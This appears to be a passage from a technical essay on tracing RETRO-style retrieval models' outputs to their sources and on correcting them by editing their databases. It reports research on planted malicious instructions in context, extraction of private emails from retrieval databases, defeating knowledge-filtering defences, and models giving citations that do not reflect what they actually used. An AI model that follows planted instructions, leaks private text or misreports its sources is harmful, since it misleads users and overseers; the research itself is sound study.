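Comparing the output with text written with retrieval off can't settle such cases, because the two texts differ after a few words and the model is then continuing a different text in each. Borgeaud and colleagues made a better comparison for existing documents by colouring each token by its loss with retrieval off minus its loss with retrieval on. This keeps the text fixed, but it removes all the passages at once, so it can't show the effect of any one passage.

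### Available, similar or causal

The search results show which passages the model received, and the colours show which ones resemble its output. Explaining the output requires knowing whether a passage caused it, which depends on what the model would have written without that passage.

In an invented example, RETRO writes that a clock tower in Velden dates from 1887. One retrieved passage gives the tower's construction date, and the other describes a flood in Velden that year. Both contain "1887", so both could be coloured as matches. The model may have relied on the first passage, on both, or on neither if its weights hold the date.

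*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls attribution "corroborative" when it identifies sources that support a statement and "contributive" when it identifies sources that cause it. When a model misreads a passage, the passage contributes to the statement without supporting it, as may have happened with the beavers and the rocks. A passage can also support a true statement without having contributed to it, if the statement came from the model's weights.

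### Removing a passage and running the model again

To measure what a passage contributed, an experimenter can keep the written text fixed, delete the passage and run the model again. For passage j, the effect on a token is

effect of j = log p(token | earlier text, all passages) − log p(token | earlier text, all passages except j)

A positive number means the passage made the token more probable. The formula resembles the one Norlund and colleagues used to compare the model with and without retrieval, except that only one passage is removed.

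RETRO suits this test well. Its encoder handles each passage separately, so deleting one doesn't change how the others are encoded for that chunk. The text also keeps its position, whereas deleting a passage from a prompt shifts everything after it. However, the remaining passages take over the deleted one's share of the attention, so the test measures both the loss of one passage and the greater influence of the others.

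The table gives invented probabilities for "1887" after "The clock tower in Velden was built in". In the first case, passage A gives the year and passage B describes a tower in another town. In the second, A and B are two copies of the same article.

| Passages the model reads | Different passages: probability | Effect of removal (bits) | Two copies: probability | Effect of removal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
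| A and B | 0.53 | – | 0.53 | – |
| B only | 0.03 | 4.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.60 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 4.7 | 0.02 | 4.7 |

When the passages differ, removing one at a time correctly identifies A as the source of the year and shows that B slightly lowered that year's probability. If the passages are two copies of the same text, removing either changes almost nothing because the other still supplies the date. Someone who tested only one passage at a time would conclude that the year was stored in the model's weights, although the model gives it a probability of only 2% without the passages.

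This problem occurs in RETRO's own examples. For *Great Circle*, the All-Ireland final, Daniel Radcliffe and *Hamlet*, the first search returned two versions of the same page or scene. Removing one passage at a time might still work for the All-Ireland final, because the two versions end at different points and only one reaches the word "Tyrone".

When the model wrote the second chunk of the *Hamlet* sample, both retrieved passages included the lines it needed, so removing either one alone would probably have changed little. For the third chunk, one passage broke off after Francisco's "sick at heart" and moved to the prologue of *Romeo and Juliet*. Only the other passage continued *Hamlet*, so removing it would probably have made the prediction much worse.

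Average scores fit this pattern. On C4, the smallest RETRO scored 0.83 bits per byte with two passages, 0.84 with one and 0.98 with none. Removing the second passage worsened the score by 0.01, and removing both worsened it by 0.15. Duplicates may explain only part of this, since a lower-ranked passage can also be less useful.

### How often do duplicates hide a cause?

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in long documents that state the same fact more than once, for example in a chart and in the text. They gave a model six pages and covered the place that a benchmark lists as the source of the answer, then covered every place where they had found the fact. The table shows how many previously correct answers remained correct in each case.

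| Model | One place covered | Every known place covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

Between 41% and 56% of the answers survived the first test but failed the second, so they depended on the fact but not on that one place. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model. The researchers also chose inputs that contained a copy, so the percentages don't measure how often removal tests fail in general.

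Removing all copies together solves much of the problem, but the experimenter has to find them first. When a program searched for copies and a model checked each one, survival fell to between 32% and 38% for the three smaller models. For a single RETRO chunk, the experimenter doesn't need to find copies, because there are only four combinations of keeping or removing its two passages, and the program can run them all. But a token in the last chunk of a full sequence can depend on 62 passages from 31 searches, which gives 2⁶² combinations, too many to run.

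To handle many sources, ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes random selections of sentences from the context and records the probability of the original response each time. It often uses only 32 selections, even for a context of 98 sentences. It then fits a linear formula that predicts this probability (on a logit scale) from the sentences present, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its score. In tests on question answering and news summaries with two models, ContextCite predicted the effects of removals at least as well as four simpler methods, including removing one sentence at a time.

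Such scores can help find malicious instructions in a context. When researchers planted some, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This was an easy case for the method, because the instructions appeared once and changed the response a lot.

A linear formula can't represent the fact that either of two copies is enough. In the Velden example, removing A raises the loss by 0.1 bits while B is present and by 4.6 bits once B is gone, so A and B each have an average effect of about 2.4 bits. Yuan and colleagues observed credit being split this way in practice. When copies were present, the listed source got about a third of the score it would otherwise have had, although all the copies together got about as much as a single source normally does.

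A removal test cannot show which of two identical copies the model used. RETRO may have used both, because one cross-attention step can draw on more than one passage.

Newer methods mainly reduce the computation needed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare the model's output probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids fitting a separate formula. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes AT2, which learns to use attention weights to predict the effects of removing text. It performs about as well as methods that need much more computation. All these studies put the text in the prompt, but the principle of removing text and measuring the change also applies to RETRO.

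### What the printed passages leave out

The program can't print a source passage for knowledge stored in the weights. If "1887" remains likely after the program removes every passage, the weights are sufficient to produce it. That doesn't prove the weights supplied "1887" when the passages were present, because either source may have been sufficient. With the fact-lookup model of Zhao and colleagues, a reader can at least see when the model queries its database. RETRO reads its passages at every position after the first 63 tokens, whether or not the prediction requires them.

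Older passages can also influence a token through self-attention, but DeepMind coloured each chunk by comparing it only with the passages retrieved just before it. In the beaver sample, searching with the second and third chunks returned the same passage. If an experimenter deleted that passage from only the later results, the model could still use what it had taken from the earlier ones, so a thorough test would have to delete it from both.

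The passages also don't show why the search returned them. Readers can see that an article about *The Dutch House* resembles one about *Great Circle*, but the retriever compares averaged BERT embeddings, whose entries have no labels. Readers therefore can't tell whether the title, the publication date or the style of the first sentence brought the article to the top. The printout also doesn't show whether the search missed a better passage.

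Cross-attention gives every passage token a weight, but these weights are not a reliable guide to what the model took from the passage. A token with a large weight has little effect if its value vector is close to zero. RETRO's encoder also mixes information between words, so the vector for "tower" may encode the year 1887. A large weight on "tower" would then not show whether the model used the word or the year.

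Experiments with ordinary models confirm that attention isn't a reliable guide. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored each source by its average attention weight, the method worked nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. AT2's results suggest that attention weights contain useful information once a program has learned which ones matter from the effects of removing sources.

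### When passages and weights disagree

Changing a fact in the retrieved passages puts them in conflict with the model's weights, which deleting a passage doesn't do. If an experimenter changes 1887 to 1912 in every passage, the model followed the passages if it writes 1912 and relied on its weights if it still writes 1887.

*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) replaced the correct answer in the context with a false one and found that the model strongly tended to copy the false answer. When it copied, almost all of the measured effect came from the answer's tokens, while the words for the subject and the relation had effects close to zero.

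Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied this kind of test on a larger scale. They asked six models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 800 questions each, with five retrieved passages in the prompt. When an answer repeated a number from the passages, usually a year, they changed that number throughout the passages and asked again. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest still gave the original number in 1.2% of the cases that gave a clear result, and the largest did so in 13.3%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 15.7%, so size isn't the only factor.

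The test is easy to get wrong. At first, the researchers left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still get "2016" from the title "2016 Summer Olympics". This roughly doubled their estimates of how often models answered from memory.

The percentages also depend on how plausible the false fact is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date 4.6% of the time when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the date from the passages, added the date it had learned in training, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. These answers don't fit neatly into either category.

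Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of those 220. Asking RETRO the same question with retrieval off would therefore show whether its weights contain the answer, but not whether it used that knowledge when the passages were available.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether other attribution methods could identify the answers that came from memory. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. The best approach averaged about 0.79 by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages at the position of the disputed value.

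Removal can still be a good test despite these low scores, because it measures whether the model needed a passage, whereas substitution measures whether the model follows the passage or its weights when they conflict. A model can use a passage that agrees with its weights and still not follow an altered version of it. The substitution experiment would then count the original answer as coming from the weights.

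Models sometimes contradict a retrieved passage even when it is correct. To find out why, Sun, Zang and colleagues (*ReDeEP*, 2024) examined Llama-2-7B with retrieved text in its prompt. For each attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer), they took the context tokens that received the most attention and measured how similar their vectors were to the vector of the token being written. They also measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the predicted probabilities, and treated this change as a sign of knowledge from the weights.

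Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 scored higher in truthful answers than in answers with false or unsupported statements. The differences tended to be larger in heads that copy information from one position to another (a correlation of 0.41). In the later feed-forward layers, the scores were higher when the answer was false. Because these scores only roughly indicate what the model used, the researchers also intervened directly. Disturbing the copying heads or amplifying the selected feed-forward layers changed the loss on truthful answers more than doing the same to other heads or layers.

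In most errors, the heads attended to the right information, but the model lost it in later processing. This is further evidence that attention to a passage doesn't prove the passage determined the answer. RETRO could have the same problem, since feed-forward layers follow its cross-attention, but its passages enter the model differently, so the results for particular heads may not carry over.

### Do citations show what the model used?

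RETRO doesn't write citations, but many systems that put retrieved passages in the prompt do, and those citations don't always show where a statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually used the passage. A model that answers from what it learned in training and then finds a passage that agrees can produce a correct but unfaithful citation, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

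In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model's citation can be changed. Their model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

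The citation moved for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based collections, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, were no better overall. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

This shows that a few shared words can lead the model to cite a passage. Khan and Bhuyan also treat every citation that moved as unfaithful. That is less certain, because the altered passage did contain part of the claim, and a citation that moved in the second run may still have been faithful in the first.

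Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on short questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then moved internal vectors from one run to the other to see which ones changed the model's preference for starting a citation. One important signal came from early layers, which mark a name that occurs in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda". The vector at the answer itself was not among the most influential.

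When the researchers strengthened the components involved in citing, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had missed, while its answers hardly changed. Citing therefore seems to be partly separate from answering. These results come from one model answering simple questions, each with a single document. They also strengthened the same components on 6,808 questions that draw on several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the components matter there too, but nearly all of the citation errors remained.

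In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory came with a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. Automatic checks of whether a passage supports the claim couldn't tell the two groups apart. The researchers' explanation is that a model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But they had removed the original value from every passage, so the passages contradicted the answers from memory, and a good checker should have detected this. The result may be due as much to checkers missing a changed date as to how models choose citations.

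### Tracing an ordinary model back to its training data

A model without retrieval has no passages to remove, but researchers can still ask whether a training document influenced its output. The direct test would be to delete the document, retrain the model and compare its outputs. For a model of RETRO's size, each document tested would require retraining on hundreds of billions of tokens.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They start from the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect a probability. For an output y and a training text z, the estimate is

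influence of z on y ≈ ∇log p(y)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z)

∇log p(y) and ∇log p(z) are the gradients for the output y and the training text z, and H describes the curvature of the training loss as the weights change. The number is large when giving z more weight in training would have made y more probable. For a network with 7.5 billion weights, H would have about 56 billion billion entries, so researchers must approximate it. Removing a passage from RETRO, by contrast, requires running the model only once more and gives the exact change in probability, although duplicate passages can make that change misleading.

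OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and the trillions of tokens in its training data, but it does not look for what caused the output. To search quickly, it uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text. Each comparison halves the part left to search, so about 40 comparisons are enough for a trillion tokens. It then keeps the longest matches and ranks the documents that contain them with BM25.

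Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another tool on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones, which many other documents share. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of 7 tokens, which often contain no renamed variable.

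A match in OLMoTrace, like a coloured run in RETRO's samples, shows that the words exist in a source, but not that the source caused the model to write them. RETRO's passages have the advantage that the model received them while it was writing, and there are few enough to test their effect by removing them. An OLMoTrace match is from the training data, and may be one of thousands of texts that influenced the same weights.

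RETRO needs both kinds of tracing because its training text and its database came from the same collection. A copy of *Hamlet* could have influenced the weights during training and then been retrieved as a passage. Removing the passage would measure only the effect of retrieving it.

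## Can the model be corrected by changing its database?

An edit to RETRO's database takes effect at the next search, without retraining. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that operators could add new documents to keep the model up to date at a small fraction of the cost of retraining. Operators could also erase private text so that the model could no longer retrieve it, and filter out documents that led it to write biased or toxic text. In DeepMind's announcement, Borgeaud and colleagues called the database "a route for direct interventions" to make the model's writing safer.

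The RETRO researchers also warned that a model that can search its training data can copy private text directly, which worsens an existing privacy problem. They noted that retrieval could amplify biases in the data, and that the retriever could add its own bias through the passages it selects. They called for more work on these effects. Their main experiments did not test updating, erasing or filtering the database's contents.

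### Adding newer text

Adding a document takes very little computation. At the speed of NVIDIA's *InstructRetro* project, one GPU could embed a 2,000-token news article (about 32 chunks) in roughly 0.02 seconds.

RETRO can also use a database it didn't have during training. Borgeaud and colleagues retrofitted a model with Wikipedia as its database, then replaced Wikipedia with 174 billion tokens of web pages from C4. The model's perplexity on Wikitext-103 fell from 18.97 to 10.23 without further training. Much of this gain probably came from web pages that copy Wikipedia articles, but it still shows that the model can use new text immediately.

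Correcting an outdated fact is harder than supplying a missing one, because the weights already favour an answer. Suppose the invented town of Velden has a new mayor, Lind, but the model was trained on texts that name the old one, Berg. After "The mayor of Velden is", the weights alone make "Berg" 400 times as probable as "Lind". If a new passage raises the final score of "Lind" by 4, the ratio falls by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and "Berg" is still seven times as probable. The passage would have to raise the score by 8 to make "Lind" seven times as probable as "Berg". If the model had not learned who was mayor, many names would share the probability, and a rise of 4 might be enough.

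The old answer may also remain in the database. RETRO's retriever ranks passages by similarity, regardless of date, so it can retrieve any of the old pages about Berg instead of the one new page about Lind. For the article on the Tokyo Paralympics, one of the retrieved passages still gave the dates planned before the postponement. An update therefore often requires finding and removing old pages as well as adding a new one.

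For a direct test, researchers could choose a fact that changed after training, add a passage with the new version to the database, and check which version the model predicts. DeepMind ran a similar test on Wikipedia articles from September 2021, but its database was older than the articles. Adding news from that month to the database would have tested whether the model could be updated this way.

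Evidence from related systems is mixed. When researchers altered a date in all the passages in a model's prompt, the model's answers usually matched the altered passages. But that experiment left no passage with the old date. RETRO's question-answering results also suggest that it may rely less on its passages than a model that has them in its prompt.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also tested RETRO on the TruthfulQA questions with different databases. It chose the true answer 24.8% of the time with its training corpus, a general collection of text, and 24.2% of the time with Wikipedia, so switching to an encyclopedia did not make the model more truthful on this test.

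### Deleting text

Most chunks in RETRO's database appear in two entries, so an editor who wants to delete a paragraph has to remove it from both. The editor also has to delete any copies of the document, and a filter can easily miss slightly altered ones, as DeepMind's attempt to keep test articles out of its data shows.

Deleting every copy of a text from the database prevents RETRO from retrieving it, but the weights may still contain it because RETRO trained on the same collection that fills its database. Emptying the whole database would be like switching retrieval off, which leaves RETRO predicting about as well as a plain transformer.

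Deleting a text from the database may still stop the model from reciting it. Without retrieved passages, RETRO failed to continue *Hamlet*, so its weights apparently didn't store the scene word for word, or at least the model didn't readily reproduce it. But this is only one sample, and a model's weights can store other texts exactly.

For deletion to be complete, the weights must never have learned the text. Zhao and colleagues met this condition for single facts by leaving them out of their fact-lookup model's training loss. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) did it for whole documents, which they divided by legal risk. They trained a network of 1.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of text that was in the public domain or under permissive software licences. More than half of it was code, and about a quarter was legal text. Copyrighted news and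 books, private emails and other risky text went only into a database, which the network searched using the kNN-LM method. Because the network never trained on this text, the operator can remove an author's work by deleting it from the database if the author objects.

The researchers compared this system with Pythia, a model of similar size whose training data included much copyrighted text. The table gives perplexities for some of the eight kinds of text they tested the database on.

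| Test text | SILO, weights only | SILO with database | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the database closed 91% of the gap between SILO and Pythia, but the test conditions favoured SILO. For each test, the researchers built SILO a database from the same kind of text, such as emails for the email test. Pythia had no database, and it moved ahead again when they gave it one. The average also combines large wins with clear losses. Clinical notes, news and emails often repeat stock wording, which kNN-LM can copy, but SILO remained well behind on books and Wikipedia.

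Min and colleagues also tried putting a retrieved passage in the prompt, which closed only 27% of the gap. They traced much of the problem to the network's own predictions. Perplexity improved a lot when they used Pythia for these predictions and kept SILO's network for the search. The reverse swap helped much less. A network trained mostly on code and legal text seems poor at using other kinds of text, even when it receives a relevant passage. RETRO also depends on its network to read the passages, so a RETRO model trained this way might have the same weakness.

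The researchers tested deletion with the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured perplexity on each novel using a database that included the other six, then using one of the same size that included none of the series. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the novels, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 for the network alone. Deleting the novels therefore removed 80% of the improvement from the database, and the rest came from other books. Pythia, whose training data includes the series, scored 10.1, but the novels can't be removed from its weights by deleting a file.

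The guarantee covers only the deleted text. The network could still learn who the Harry Potter characters are from a legal document about a dispute over Harry Potter. Until someone asks for a deletion, the system can copy protected text from its database, and Min and colleagues note that its operator may still need permission to use that text. They also warn that training on old, out-of-copyright books may strengthen racial bias. Deleting database entries can't remove any such bias, because it would be in the weights.

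### Keeping private text private

Borgeaud and colleagues proposed a similar division for private data. Developers could train the network with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the weights, and then supply private text through the database. In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested putting private data only in the database, though without differential privacy. They used kNN-LM with a GPT-2 model and about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron as the private data.

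The researchers then tried to extract private text from four versions of the system. They counted the telephone numbers, email addresses and web addresses they recovered from 1,000 outputs. In a separate test, they counted how many of 5,000 outputs closely resembled a private email.

| Where the emails were | Perplexity on emails | Private details recovered | Outputs close to a private email |
|---|---|---|---|
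| Nowhere | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| In the weights | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| In the database | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| In both | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Putting the emails only in the database improved prediction but didn't keep them private. Huang and colleagues conclude that a private database leaks more than a network trained on the same data. Their figures support this for telephone numbers and addresses, but the risk looks about equal for whole emails, which 591 outputs resembled with the database and 620 with the trained network.

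The database makes private details easier to remove, provided they are also absent from the weights. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the telephone numbers and addresses in the database's emails with other text. They then recovered at most one private detail if the network that made the predictions had also trained on the cleaned emails, but between 16 and 23, depending on the replacement text, if it had trained on the originals. Cleaning both the database and the network's training data raised perplexity only from 16.12 to 16.38 with the best replacement.

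The problem is clearer with whole emails. The researchers took the version with emails in both its training data and its database, and replaced the entire database with public Wikipedia text. The number of outputs close to a private email fell only from 656 to 561, because the network had learned from the emails during training. When they used a network that had never trained on the emails, the number fell to zero, but perplexity rose to 33.60.

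Huang and colleagues caution that their findings on kNN-LM may not apply to RETRO, which works differently. Still, a model that can copy a scene of *Hamlet* from its passages could presumably copy a private letter in the same way. Operators can limit this risk by giving each user a different database, even though everyone shares the same weights. If only the owner of some emails can use the database that contains them, other users can't extract them from it. Huang and colleagues didn't study this case because an outside attacker would have no access to the system.

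### Filtering out toxic passages

Wang and colleagues tested filtering with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that measures whether a model continues a prompt with insults, threats or other toxic language. Some of the prompts are themselves toxic. The researchers compared their 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO with the plain GPT of similar size, using first RETRO's training corpus and then Wikipedia as the database.

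They also tried choosing less toxic passages. RETRO normally received the two nearest passages, but in the other versions the program found the nearest five or ten and gave the model the two least toxic. The percentages in the table estimate how often each model produced toxic text.

| Model and database | Passages to choose from | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
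| GPT, no database | – | 37% | 74% | 27% |
| RETRO, training corpus | 2 | 40% | 76% | 30% |
| RETRO, training corpus | 5 | 39% | 77% | 29% |
| RETRO, training corpus | 10 | 39% | 76% | 29% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 2 | 35% | 73% | 25% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 5 | 35% | 71% | 26% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 10 | 35% | 71% | 26% |

RETRO was slightly more toxic than GPT when it retrieved from its training corpus and slightly less toxic when it retrieved from Wikipedia. A second measure, which scored each model's worst outputs from 0 to 1, gave the same order (0.46 for RETRO with its training corpus, 0.44 for GPT and 0.43 for RETRO with Wikipedia).

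Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the search. A toxic prompt resembles toxic passages, so the search returns them and the model continues in the same tone. In support, they report that the passages from the training corpus had an average toxicity of 0.177, compared with 0.146 for the model's own text and 0.132 for passages from Wikipedia.

They also write that toxicity rose more on toxic prompts than on the others, as their explanation predicts. The worst outputs' scores did, rising by 0.02 on toxic prompts and 0.01 on the others. But the percentages in the table rose by 2 points on toxic prompts and 3 points on the others, so this part of the evidence is weak.

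Choosing the least toxic passages changed the overall result by at most one point. The researchers suspect that passages further down the ranking resemble the prompt less, so the network gives them little weight when it generates text. Alternatively, a toxic prompt may retrieve ten toxic passages, so even the two mildest are still toxic.

Changing the database made a difference of only five points. Even with Wikipedia, where insults are rare, RETRO produced toxic text for most of the toxic prompts. Most of its toxicity must therefore have come from the prompts combined with the weights, which were trained on web text.

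A cleaner database can also reduce the benefit of retrieval. DeepMind's largest RETRO gained almost nothing on web pages from a database the size of Wikipedia. Operators who replace a large web collection with an encyclopedia might therefore give up most of the improvement in prediction for a small reduction in toxicity. Removing only the toxic documents from a large collection would be a better compromise, but NVIDIA's test didn't include it.

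Wang and colleagues warn that inaccurate, biased or outdated text in the database can make RETRO's output worse, and in general anyone who can write to the database can influence what the model writes.

### Withholding dangerous knowledge

A developer could keep accurate but dangerous information, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, out of both the weights and the database. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested keeping it out of the weights by removing text about hazardous biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models.

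The filter first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, 8–9% of the total. Another version used a small trained classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage of training, so that more harmless ones could stay. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers measured the effect with questions about related but harmless biology. When the models judged each answer without seeing the other choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests did not fall. The filtered models still performed well below the unfiltered model after further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail after a few hundred steps of such training,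 while filtering remained effective for 10,000 steps.

The filtered models did much better when they received the missing information as text. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another language model write a question about each. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. They could still understand text about the facts that filtering had removed. The questions were meant to be easy for anyone with the abstract, so the test doesn't show that a filtered model could carry out a difficult project using such texts.

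A model can use a fact that its weights never learned, so changing its database can help correct it. For the same reason, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights isn't enough if someone else can supply it. For models that a company runs on its own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a separate database of sensitive knowledge that only trusted users can access. A company can't enforce this restriction once it has published the weights, because anyone can then connect the model to another database. The researchers add that people who can search for such text can also read it themselves, so the model may give them little extra help.

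Another method, circuit breaking, trains the network further so that dangerous text no longer produces its usual internal activity, which can make the model worse at reading such text. Models with this training resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. However, no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further on the subject and supplied the text.

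### Is a readable memory safer?

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, made a broader case for external memory in *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* (2022). He argued that training a trillion parameters is an implausible way to store facts such as the 824th digit of pi, and that future systems would more likely keep detailed knowledge in external stores and use their weights for common sense and frequently used skills. RETRO had already used external memory in a similar way when it continued the digits of pi from a retrieved passage.

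Drexler expected such stores to contain quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs) as well as ordinary text. A QNR is a network of embeddings that take the place of words, with the links between them taking the place of grammar. This format could express things that are hard to put into words, such as the exact differences between two faces, but it would be harder to read than RETRO's passages. In the worst plausible case, Drexler thought, people could identify an entry's subject but not understand its content.

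The safety argument is about corrigibility, meaning that people can correct a system without it resisting. If each concept or rule has its own entry, people could find and change it much as they would edit a list of statements. Many AI systems could share one store, so a single correction would reach all of them without anyone having to change the experiences or rewards each system learned from. AI systems could also learn from recorded science and history, which would be safer than learning everything by trial and error in the real world.

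A commenter on Drexler's post objected that forcing a system to keep its knowledge in a readable form might only move the unreadable part elsewhere. An unrestricted network may do well because it represents the world in complicated ways that people can't follow. If so, a network with a readable store that does equally well is probably still using those representations in the parts its designers left unrestricted. More powerful training methods would make this harder to prevent.

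In reply, Drexler wrote that the design of a system affects where it keeps its knowledge. An AI service with a narrow task could have enough capacity for that task but not vastly more, and would get everything else from the shared store. Drexler also rejected the idea of a single agent that learns everything. He expected many specialised services instead, though these could still contain unreadable networks for skills such as fluent conversation.

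The experiments on language models partly support both sides. Giving RETRO a huge readable database apparently did little to reduce the knowledge stored in its weights, whereas Zhao and colleagues kept some facts out of the weights by changing the training loss. A developer can therefore influence where a model stores facts, but has to train the network for that purpose. These experiments are about simple facts, though, so they don't show that a developer could do the same with the complicated representations that worried the commenter.

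Editing the database also does little to change goals and habits if these are in the weights. In NVIDIA's toxicity test, for example, a much cleaner database barely changed the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues also found that retrieval had little effect on the variety of RETRO's texts or its use of vocabulary, and they attribute both mostly to the main network.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and behaviour. Filtering training data worked well in their experiments on biology, but other researchers who filtered out toxic and harmful text had less success, and some of their models became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents. A tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on such knowledge, and a model may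 even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If removing such text before training doesn't reliably change a habit, removing it from a database after training is even less likely to, because the weights stay the same.

A store could hold more than facts. Drexler expected it to include rules, plans and detailed models of human values, which an AI system could consult before acting. Editors could then correct a badly worded rule just as they would a wrong date. But the system's weights would still determine whether it looks up the rule and follows it.
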